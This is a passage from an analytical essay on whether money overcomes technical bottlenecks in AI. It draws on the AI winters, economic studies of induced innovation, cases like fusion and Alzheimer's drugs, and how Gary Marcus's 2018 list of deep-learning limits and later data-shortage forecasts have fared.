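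This collapse is weak evidence about the limits of AI, though people often date the second AI winter from it, because the customers had found a cheaper way to run the same programs. If expert systems had been thriving, cheaper computers should have helped to sell more of them. Expert-system companies still struggled, and only the knowledge bottleneck and the weak demand described above can explain that part of the slump.

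Still, the two failures affected each other. Roland and Shiman write that the collapse of the Lisp-machine market and start-ups' delays in delivering products turned opinion against AI just as Schwartz arrived at DARPA. Investors who lost money on Symbolics may not have cared whether the hardware or the method was to blame.

### Did the bottleneck cause the winter?

A comparison with relational databases, which companies use to store and search their records, is the best evidence that the difficulty of extracting unwritten knowledge from staff held back expert systems. As Haigh points out, databases also began as an unproven idea in research laboratories, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold them in the same years. Database companies such as Oracle became enormous, so general distrust of new software can't explain why expert systems failed. Companies could use a database without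 first extracting unwritten knowledge from their staff. But demand may also explain some of the difference, since almost every company needed a database and far fewer needed an expert system.

Schwartz's decision supports the same conclusion. He withdrew funding for explicitly technical reasons, while the evidence for the cuts of the 1970s is not quite so clear. He also had great influence because DARPA provided most federal support for AI, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains.

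But DARPA's budget was already tight in 1986, yet the agency still renewed both shell contracts under Schwartz's predecessor. The obstacle was the same in both years, so the timing of the cut depended partly on who was in charge. *ARPA and SCI* criticises Roland and Shiman for dwelling on individual managers, arguing that the technologies failed because they were too hard for the time. That seems right about the final result, since no manager could have made 30,000 hand-written rules work, but it is less convincing about when the funding stopped.

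So the bottleneck was probably a necessary cause of the slump in expert systems, but the hardware market, tight budgets and inflated expectations also affected its depth and timing. Some of the business survived. The US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994, and Oracle and other database companies built rule-based features into their products.

### Learning from data instead

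Researchers got past the bottleneck by having programs learn from examples instead of asking specialists for rules, as Jelinek's speech group at IBM did. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks called this approach "big data, small program".

IBM's researchers were doing this before the expert-systems boom began. The work had a commercial incentive too, because IBM hoped speech recognition would create a new market for its mainframes. But hardly any of the money in the AI boom went to such work. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed learning programs that start from random networks in two sentences, because none had succeeded. Many of the people the rewards attracted had learned from books like hers.

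Learning from data needed a lot of text and processing power, and both were scarce, so it spread one task at a time, as Haigh describes in his Communications of the ACM column on the years between the booms. In the mid-1980s Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service. There are only ten digits, so this took far less data than reading sentences would have. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most research on parsing sentences. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

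Expert systems also handled uncertain evidence badly, often attaching more or less arbitrary degrees of confidence to their conclusions. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them consistently as evidence arrives. These networks made reasoning less brittle, but in Pearl's version human experts still had to define how the beliefs were related.

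Senator describes large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, this time from internet text. They have largely bypassed the old bottleneck for general knowledge, about four decades after researchers identified it. But while an engineer could read XCON's rules and see why it had added a cabinet, people can hardly inspect the billions of numbers in a language model, and the text it was trained on contains errors.

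It is hard to say when the field as a whole recovered. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) was already asking whether a new winter was coming, and thought researchers could prevent one. This implies he considered the old one over. But according to Haigh, attendance at AI conferences did not return to its 1986 level until the early 2010s.

### The episodes compared

The table lists the main cuts since 1966. US consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1960 and threefold since 1985, so the amounts in today's dollars are approximate.

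| Episode and obstacle | Who paid | Size in today's dollars | Was a workable route known? | What fell | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966: choosing between meanings | US agencies | $140–220 million over a decade | No | Nearly all US government support | About 20 years |
| Neural networks, 1969: training several layers | US Navy and others | Unknown | From 1974, but few people knew of it | Interest and funding | About 17 years |
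| ARPA's rules, around 1970: no technical obstacle | US military | Unknown | Not applicable | Money without conditions | About 10 years, with conditions |
| British AI, 1973: combinatorial explosion | Science Research Council | Unknown | Only for one problem at a time | Mainly the Edinburgh laboratory | 10 years |
| DARPA speech research, 1976: understanding speech | DARPA | Unknown | Yes, at IBM, but it needed faster computers | Follow-on funding | About 8 years |
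| Lisp machines, 1987: no obstacle in AI itself | Companies and investors | Market of about $1.5 billion | Yes, cheaper workstations | The whole product | Never |
| Expert systems, from 1987: knowledge acquisition | Companies and investors | About $3 billion in 1985 alone | Only outside the paradigm, and it needed more data and computing power | Start-ups, grants, conference attendance | About 25 years, by attendance |
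| Strategic Computing, from 1987: the same | DARPA | About $2.7 billion over ten years | The same | Expert-system and vehicle projects | Vehicles, nearly 20 years |
| Alvey, late 1980s: the same | British government and industry | £350 million at the time | The same | The planned second phase | Unclear |
| Fifth Generation, 1992: the same, and conversation | Japanese government | About $0.9 billion over ten years | The same | The project | Never, in that form |

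Machine translation and expert systems are the two best examples of fields that an obstacle stalled for a long time. In both fields, the approach that eventually worked needed more data and computing power than anyone could afford at the time, so a larger reward could not have made it practical at once. While the obstacle remained, the products were not worth their price to most customers, so sales could not fund a long search for a solution. Nearly all the money supported one family of methods, and it ran out too soon. The expert-systems boom lasted less than ten years, while the statistical approach to speech recognition took more than twenty to get from IBM's laboratory to home computers.

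Neural networks fit this pattern only in part, because a training method existed for years before many people noticed it. The combinatorial explosion hardly fits, because programmers could work around it one problem at a time, and each success was useful by itself. In each of the two best examples, one approach stalled while AI research as a whole kept moving.

A forecaster should be careful about drawing a general rule from so few cases. Suppose machine translation, neural networks and expert systems were independent tests, and an obstacle stalled progress in all three. Even if such obstacles caused long stalls only 37 percent of the time, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing long stalls in all three cases. With two cases, a rate of only 22 percent would give the same 5 percent chance. The last four rows of the table also count as roughly one case, because the programmes shared a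 method and the Americans and the British were both responding to Japan.

The list is also biased because it includes only episodes of decline. It would omit an obstacle that researchers overcame in a year or that investors waited out. Estimating how often named obstacles lead to long stalls would require a list of every obstacle people once considered serious, including the many that were forgotten because they caused no trouble.

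## Whether money buys technical solutions: evidence from other technologies

AI's history contains only two or three tests of whether a large reward gets a hard problem solved. Other industries provide many more, which economists study as cases of induced innovation, the thesis that higher prices or larger markets lead inventors to work on particular problems. Economists have good evidence that money attracts inventors, but far fewer studies examine whether those inventors succeed.

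### Prices, markets and bottlenecks

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes expensive relative to the others, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for centuries, and he thought this explained why most inventions saved labour. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and has no reason to prefer saving on one input over another. Even after wages rise, a machine that saves $1,000 of coal a year is worth as much as one that saves $1,000 of labour.

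The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg offers a way around this objection in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). He points out that firms always want to cut costs, so that motive can't explain why they work on one problem rather than another. A visible bottleneck often does explain it. In 1900 Frederick W. Taylor exhibited cutting tools made of a new steel that made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of about 22. Existing machine tools could not withstand such speeds. Engineers in the trade could see what needed fixing and roughly what a fix would be worth, and over the next decade manufacturers redesigned the machines' frames, gears and controls.

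Rosenberg also suspected that the threat of a loss focuses attention better than the hope of a gain. In 1825, after skilled spinners in Manchester went on strike, their employers begged the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he invented an automatic spinning machine.

All this resembles the argument that strong incentives will overcome AI's technical bottlenecks. But Rosenberg described his examples as problems with solutions "within the capacity of society at the time", and his article also mentions a problem that had no such solution. Sixteenth-century armourers knew what firearms did to armour, and they had rich customers whose lives depended on a remedy. But armour thick enough to protect the wearer was too heavy to wear. The duc de Guise's suit of 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces, and by the middle of the next century most infantrymen wore nothing stronger than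 a leather jerkin.

The economist Jacob Schmookler emphasised market size rather than prices. In 1966 he showed that inventions and sales tend to rise together and argued that sales were mainly the cause. But a good invention also increases sales, which complicates his argument.

Daron Acemoglu later combined the two ideas in a theory of directed technical change. In his model, as Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, summarises it, the value of a new machine design is proportional to

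p^(1/α) × Z / r

where p is the price of the finished product, Z is the quantity of the raw material that the machine processes, r is the interest rate and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Scarcity makes a design more valuable by raising p, which is roughly Hicks's point. Abundance makes it more valuable by raising Z, because the inventor can sell more machines, which is Schmookler's.

The two effects work against each other. When α = ½, the value of a design is proportional to the square of the product's price. If the supply of a material doubles and the price of the product falls by 20 percent, the value of the design rises by 28 percent (2 × 0.8² = 1.28). If the price falls by 40 percent, the value drops by 28 percent (2 × 0.6² = 0.72). Inventors therefore favor designs that use the more abundant material when buyers readily switch between products, because the price then falls only a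 little.

### How strongly inventors respond

Hanlon used the American Civil War as an unusually clean test. In 1860 British mills bought 77 percent of their raw cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. The Union Navy's blockade then cut off most of the American supply, and the mills' output fell by as much as half. Mills had to use more Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning.

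Hanlon counted patents for the three types of machine that mattered most for preparing Indian cotton. Gins separate the fibres from the seeds, openers and scutchers loosen and clean the fibres, and carding machines clean them further. Patents for these machines rose sharply compared with those for other spinning technologies and peaked three years into the war. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon calculates that the waste from Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent between 1862 and 1868.

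Price data support a similar conclusion. Indian cotton at first became much cheaper relative to American cotton. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, even though it was still far more plentiful than before. Brazil and Egypt were suppliers too small to interest inventors, and the relative prices of their cotton stayed low.

The inventors bypassed the shortage of American cotton, since nobody restored the supply during the war. Conditions were also very favourable, because textiles accounted for over 11 percent of British patents from 1855 to 1883 and the inventors were improving machines that already worked. Even so, they reduced waste by less than a third.

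Energy research responded more weakly. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, examined American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 groups of technologies, from solar energy to the reuse of industrial waste heat. Popp (2019) summarises the final result: in the long run, a 10 percent rise in energy prices leads to 3.5 percent more patents in 11 of these technologies, after an average lag of 3.71 years. At that rate, doubling energy prices would increase patenting by a little over a quarter.

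Patenting in most of the groups also peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. If research had stayed equally productive, patenting should not have fallen while prices rose. Popp suspected diminishing returns and tested this by measuring how often later inventors cited each year's patents, a rough guide to how useful existing knowledge was to them. Inventors patented more when energy was expensive, and also when they had more useful knowledge to build on. High prices therefore seem to encourage the most invention when the underlying science is ready.

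*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoided Schmookler's difficulty by using changes in the age of the American population to study medicines. As the baby-boom generation grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded for reasons unrelated to the drugs' quality. A 1 percent increase in the potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs and was associated with 4 to 6 percent more drugs containing an active ingredient new to the American market.

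Those figures somewhat overstate the response. A 1 percent increase in the potential market corresponded to roughly 4 percent more actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew about in proportion to sales. Acemoglu and Linn add that the extra drugs may have been less valuable than the rest.

Their model also implies that a reward can fail to attract any research at all. Suppose the company with the best drug earns π dollars a year, each dollar of research produces δ discoveries on average, and the interest rate is r. Companies enter the race until research only just pays for itself, and discoveries then arrive at a yearly rate of

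δπ − r

or not at all if this is negative. With profits of $1 billion a year, one discovery per $5 billion of research and an interest rate of 5 percent, the rate is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, or one discovery about every seven years. Now suppose the problem is ten times as hard, so that a discovery takes $50 billion. The result is 0.02 − 0.05, and nobody tries. Profits would have to exceed $2.5 billion a year before anyone did.

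The possible profits from AGI are much larger than those from any drug, which supports the incentive reply. But the companies in this model know how hard the problem is, while AI companies could spend a great deal before finding out that a problem is ten times harder than they thought.

More recent work suggests that people are slow to change fields. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) find that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty energy technologies. They estimate that raising the price of natural gas enough to cover the damage from its carbon emissions would increase clean patenting by about a third. In *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026) report a response that grows over time, especially for battery minerals and rare earths.

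All these studies mainly measure how much inventive effort people made and where they directed it. A patent count gives a slightly better valve the same weight as the first practical fuel cell, and companies can file hundreds of patents around a problem that nobody solves. Hanlon comes closest to measuring success because he also looked at waste and prices. The research therefore gives much stronger support to the incentive reply's first claim, that a large reward will lead many capable people to work on obstacle X, than to its second, that they will soon get past it.

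### The rising cost of progress

Steady progress can require ever more research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are improving, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry sustained this pace, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year, from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed one eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry has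 to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace. If chip makers had returned to their 1971 research effort in 2014, the next doubling would have taken about 2 × 18 = 36 years.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research spending is counted, and other ways of adding it up give factors between 8 and 26. Missing data on early firms would exaggerate the increase, although Bloom and colleagues took care to include companies that few people now remember.

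Research productivity also fell in farming. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields did not grow any faster. Across the American economy as a whole, including new fields, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Opening up new fields, as when electricity followed steam, has therefore not prevented the overall decline, which is reason to doubt that a new AI paradigm would make progress easy again.

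Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* criticises measuring progress in doublings. By the time of its comparison, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first had. It is unsurprising that this takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

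AI will need exponential growth, and face the rising costs that chip makers faced, if each doubling of some measure of ability makes systems only slightly more useful. It won't if small absolute gains open up large new uses. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen rapidly, but this doesn't settle the question because it doesn't account for how many more researchers worked on the problem each year.

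Moore's law is also one of the best examples for the optimists. People have repeatedly predicted its end, but for more than forty years chip makers kept finding ways to fit more transistors on a chip. To do this, they needed a research budget that never stopped growing for long.

### Three problems that resisted large rewards

Fusion power, drugs for Alzheimer's disease and self-driving cars all offered enormous rewards, and everyone could see the problem.

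A fusion reactor has to keep light atomic nuclei colliding at temperatures above 100 million degrees for long enough to release more energy than the reactor consumes. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022, an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers had delivered to it. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules after receiving 2.05, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, will not begin full fusion operation until 2039, according to a schedule announced in 2024. As of 2026, several private companies are trying to build smaller reactors sooner, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers.

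A defender of incentives can object that nobody really offered the reward for most of that time. In a 1976 plan, the US government warned that scientists might never build a practical plant on a low budget, and budgets stayed low for decades. Governments paid for nearly all the work, and a utility would have had to wait thirty years or more for any profit. So fusion does more to show that a huge eventual prize doesn't guarantee steady funding than to show that well-funded researchers fail.

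Alzheimer's disease is a harder case for the incentive view. Many millions of people have it, and an effective drug would earn tens of billions of dollars. Drug companies spent decades paying for large trials. Between 2002 and 2012 researchers tested 244 compounds, and regulators approved one, which treats only symptoms. Much of the money went to testing a single theory, that clumps of a protein called amyloid cause the disease, which means many of the failures had a common cause.

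Two antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, won full approval in the United States in 2023 and 2024. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27 percent over 18 months, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and it caused brain swelling or bleeding in some patients. As of 2026, no drug stops or reverses Alzheimer's disease. Decades of funded work eventually produced a modest treatment, which is far from what buyers wanted.

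Self-driving cars progressed quickly at first. In DARPA's first desert race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, none got much further than seven miles along a course of about 140. Five vehicles finished the next race, 18 months later. Companies then promised driverless cars on ordinary roads within a few years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. As of 2026, it carries paying passengers in several American cities with a fleet of thousands of vehicles.

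City streets took so much longer partly because the last errors are rare. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars that were equally dangerous would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a company needs about that many miles without one to show convincingly that its cars are no worse. A hundred test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years. Simulations and records of minor crashes can provide evidence sooner, but only indirect evidence of how often the cars would kill someone.

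The race to build self-driving cars was also expensive. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company Cruise at the end of 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. But Waymo kept going, largely because its parent company could afford years of losses. Forecasters who expected the problem to remain unsolved for many decades were also wrong.

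### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The table compares these cases with AI on five features that plausibly affect how fast money produces a solution. The judgements are rough.

| Problem | Quick, cheap experiments | Clear measure of success | Several routes | Proof that a solution exists | Physical or regulatory delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton, 1860s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly, since mills already used some | Little |
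| Denser chips | Fairly | Yes | Yes | No | Building factories |
| Fusion power | No | Yes | Yes | Only in stars and bombs | Building reactors |
| Alzheimer's drugs | No | Partly | Yes, but one dominated | No | Long trials, then approval |
| Self-driving cars | Yes at first, then no | Yes, but slow to read | Yes | Yes, human drivers | Permits and public trust |
| General AI | Yes on small models | For some tasks | Yes, but one dominates | Yes, with a caveat about evolution | Chips, power and, in some jobs, regulators |

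In these cases, proof that a problem could be solved was a poor predictor of whether money would solve it. Chip makers kept shrinking transistors with no guarantee that they could, while self-driving cars were slow to arrive even though human drivers had shown for a century that a brain can steer a car through traffic. The argument from human brains therefore seems less important than Yudkowsky and Soares make it.

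Cheap, quick experiments look much more important. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. A group that makes one attempt a week has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding within 50 weeks. If each attempt takes two years, a group has only about a 23 percent chance of succeeding within ten years. A funder can pay for many slow attempts at once, but researchers can't learn from one another's results until the first attempts end.

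AI as a whole resembles the fast cases. Researchers can try a new training method on a small model in days, copy a successful one at almost no cost, and sell the result without building a new kind of factory. They usually don't need permission. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, and full-size experiments are slow and very expensive.

The best comparison depends on the obstacle. The shortage of training text resembles the cotton problem, because developers can measure how much a model learns from each page and try again the next week. Unreliability in unusual situations is more like self-driving, where early gains came quickly but removing rare, serious errors took much longer. Learning on the job over several years, which Byrnes thinks current models can't do, might be closest to treating Alzheimer's, because each real test takes years.

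AI also has an advantage over self-driving cars, because people can use an unreliable system if they check its work. A program that writes correct code nine times out of ten is valuable, but a car that avoids only nine out of ten collisions still needs a driver. AI companies can therefore earn money before they solve a technical problem, which builders of fusion reactors can't. Expert systems had some of this advantage too, but too few customers found them worth the price.

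AI funding is concentrated on one approach, which is a less favourable sign. Alzheimer's research also focused heavily on one theory, amyloid, although researchers had others. Deep learning has a far better record than the amyloid theory had, so the concentration may be justified. But if critics such as LeCun are right, many of today's projects will fail for the same reason.

### Which cases people remember

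Historians tend to write about bottlenecks that somebody removed. Rosenberg collected many examples of focused effort leading to an invention, but he warned that historical examples by themselves prove nothing. He notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have failed at high rates, and most of those failures left little trace. Patent studies have a similar bias. Popp's data include only successful applications, so an inventor who spent ten years on a fuel cell and had nothing to patent does not appear in them.

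Such selection can make success look much more likely than it is. Suppose inventors work on 100 serious bottlenecks and remove 30 of them within ten years. If historians write about 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, readers will hear of 27 successes and 7 failures. Money will then seem to work 79 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent.

The bias can also favor failures, as it does in a list of AI's funding cuts. Fusion and Alzheimer's disease are famous because they have remained unsolved for so long, and self-driving cars because companies publicized such ambitious promises. A critic who treats these three as typical makes the same mistake as an optimist who treats the cotton gin as typical.

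This means we can't estimate a success rate from either set of stories. The slow cases do show that a large reward and a clearly described problem don't guarantee a quick solution. A fairer test of how often they fail to produce one is to look at obstacles that people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome. Critics of deep learning have published several lists of such obstacles.

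## What happened to the obstacles named for deep learning

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of the method and warned that it might be approaching a wall. He wrote in January 2018, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so he couldn't have chosen the limits based on how they turned out. He wanted to keep deep learning but thought AGI would also need other techniques. The list is still biased, because critics tend to write down whatever systems can't do that year, including weaknesses that are about to disappear.

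### Ten limits from 2018

Most of the tests in the table come from Marcus's own examples, and the verdicts are rough. A limit counts as solved if deep learning systems now do what he said they couldn't, and as bypassed if they get the result but his complaint still applies.

| Claim about deep learning | A fair test | Status in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Learn from one definition that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 | Models do this easily, but only after training on trillions of words | Bypassed |
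| Learns shallow patterns that transfer badly | Play a video game after someone moves the paddle or adds a wall | The best model can win nearly all the unfamiliar games in one test | Passed on benchmarks |
| Can't handle hierarchical structure | Say who set the record in "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record" | Routine | Solved for ordinary language |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Say who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" | Routine in short texts, less dependable in long ones | Solved for short texts |
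| Isn't transparent | Explain in human terms why a network gave its answer | Researchers can trace some of the steps, but far from all | Remains |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Say whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad | Routine, because models absorb such knowledge from text | Bypassed |
| Can't tell causation from correlation | Explain why taller children know more words | Models explain familiar cases and can discover the rules of simple games | Passed on benchmarks |
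| Assumes a stable world | Keep predicting well after conditions change | Models can search the web, but someone has to retrain them before their weights change | Remains |
| Gives answers that users can't fully trust | Read a stop sign that someone has lightly defaced | Attackers can still fool both vision and language models | Remains |
| Is hard to engineer with | Guarantee how a system will behave on new kinds of input | Nobody can | Remains |

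By this count, two of the ten limits have been solved and two bypassed. Systems pass tests on another two, and four remain after nearly nine years. The four that were solved or bypassed were overcome within about five years. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that the model could use an invented word after reading a single definition, and by 2023 GPT-4 was correctly answering most everyday questions like the polyester-shirt one.

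The four successes are not independent, because all of them came mostly from one advance, training large networks to predict text. AI companies scaled up this general method rather than working on each item in Marcus's list, and several of his complaints stopped mattering. This is evidence that fields find ways round their obstacles, but weaker evidence that describing an obstacle clearly draws people into solving it.

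The verdict on causation is probably the most debatable. *Deep learning – deeper flaws?* (2018), a blog post about several sceptics, describes Judea Pearl's view that machine learning could not deal with confounding, in which a hidden factor produces a misleading correlation. For example, height and vocabulary are correlated in children because both increase with age. A language model can explain this example because people have often explained it in writing, but finding an unknown cause in a set of medical records is a much harder test.

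Marcus also wrote that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. The cars did disappoint for years, but investment in AI kept growing.

### Who keeps the score

Two of the ten obstacles have been overcome under a strict standard that requires a solution. A more generous standard would raise the count to seven, including the two benchmark results and web search as a way to handle a changing world. Marcus might count none, because he doubts that systems that pass such tests understand what they are doing.

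Marcus's review of his own later work shows how much the verdict depends on who is scoring. In 2022 he wrote an essay saying that deep learning was hitting a wall. He reviewed it two years later in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked almost every statement "still true" or open. One of those statements was that machines were far from genuinely understanding language, but there is no agreed test of such understanding. He also wrote that driverless cars had still not been rolled out commercially, although Waymo had opened its service in Phoenix more than three years earlier.

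Marcus's opponents can be just as imprecise. When Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) agrees that Huang never defined the term, but also accuses Marcus of shifting the standard, because several of the ten requirements in his bet about AGI look more like requirements for superintelligence.

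The number ten is also open to question, because Marcus regarded many of the limits as versions of one failure, the inability to generalise beyond the training data. *A knockout blow for LLMs* calls this failure the central motivation of the 2018 paper. Marcus had shown it in 1997 by training small networks to copy numbers, so that the right answer for 12 was 12. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones in training, so the last digit was always 0. The networks then failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), they answered 14 (1110).

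This happened because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it. The input unit for the last digit was always off, so it sent no signal, and the weights leading from it never changed. The output unit for that digit learned to stay off. Marcus found that adding units or layers didn't help.

A modern language model can easily copy 15, but its training text contains many odd numbers and many examples of copying. Developers have widened the training data until few everyday tasks lie outside it. If the listed obstacles are really one, developers have bypassed it for common tasks, but it may remain for rare ones.

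The Tower of Hanoi puzzle gives some evidence that it is. Moving *n* discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and four need 15, but the same procedure works for any number. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment at Tufts University with a version that uses blocks. With three blocks, the best purely neural robot controller succeeded in 34 percent of attempts, while a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded in 95 percent. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded in 78 percent and the neural controllers never finished. These were robot controllers, so the largest language models might do better.

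### Marcus's present view

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, early 2026) says that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. It cites an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed, but the models stayed confident in cases where people said the evidence was thin.

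Marcus does accept that there has been progress. After the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant leaked, he praised the product in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* and credited its success to neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and explicit rules he had long recommended. One central file of the leaked code contains 486 branch points, where the program chooses between paths by a fixed rule. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports his charge that since late 2023 every AI company has wrapped its models in conventional code and nobody wants to admit it. It also cites an estimate that 98.4 percent of the assistant's code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

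A component's share of the code doesn't show how much of the difficult work it does. According to Infobae, the model now supplies the specialist knowledge that expert systems kept in their rules. The surrounding program, called a harness, manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. So Marcus seems right that rules help, but it doesn't follow that models contribute little. The episode also fits the incentive argument quite well, because companies adopted a critic's remedy once it improved their products, whether or not they gave him credit.

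OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On a physics forum, gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus's reaction that it seemed to be "a genuine advance", and that he felt vindicated because it builds symbolic models of the world. But Astra writes those symbols itself, which supports his view that symbols are useful and counts against the view that neural networks need someone else to supply them. Two months later, Marcus (2026) still complained in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that such systems are unreliable and follow instructions poorly. The mistake he admits there is that he expected investors' enthusiasm to fade much sooner than it did.

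### The data shortage

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality training text to run out before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they accounted for evidence that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and other curated sources, and moved the median date for all usable public text to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for uncertainty in each figure raises the median to 510 trillion. Developers would discard most of this as low quality but could train on the rest several times, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Counting from 2024, they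 would reach 400 trillion in about 4.2 years, in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues thought the field would probably get past the shortage. Paying people to write more would be too expensive, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They had more hope for synthetic data, though models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the results.

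Developers applied that last point in reinforcement learning. A model can try the same mathematics problem many times and learn from each attempt, because a program marks its answers. Developers also let models write out long reasoning before they answer, which improves the answers without new training text. Both methods were in commercial use by the end of 2024, about two years after the first version of the projection.

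Researchers got around this obstacle without removing it, since models still need about as much text as before to learn a language. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limited data already reduces the gains from pre-training, and that the shortage of good internet text tended to slow AI progress in 2025. New techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This workaround may also have a limit, if Depue is right about the supply of checkable problems.

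Forethought, a research organisation, is mainly interested in what happens if AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can also learn Go. AI systems doing research inside a data centre might therefore invent an algorithm that learns from little data and then apply it to ordinary jobs.

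Forethought expects two things to slow AI research done by AI systems. First, today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of pages about it, and no such pages will exist for a technique that an AI system has just invented. Second, data better than anything people can produce will be harder to make than data that matches human work. But Forethought thinks these handicaps will slow each advance by about the same proportion. If successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress will still accelerate.

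That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap made the first advance take one and a half times as long, the second three times and the third six times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new technique has no existing literature when it first appears. That reason is plausible but untested.

Forethought is also much less confident about the period before AI systems match human researchers. It says data limits might significantly delay that point, particularly if skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to new tasks. Forecasts of a stall in the next few years are about that period, so the argument is weaker against them than its title implies.

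Forethought suggests gathering data on ordinary work by recording 1,000 people in each occupation for four months, which would yield more than 300 years of experience. But each record would cover only four months, so it would not show how a purchasing decision turned out two years later. The "Goodhart Singularity" argument therefore still holds for jobs in which results take years to appear.

### The plateau of 2024

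In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* recounts that the technology news site The Information had just reported trouble with Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than its predecessor. Employees who used the finished model said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might be no better than earlier models at programming. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and described it as the company's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning.

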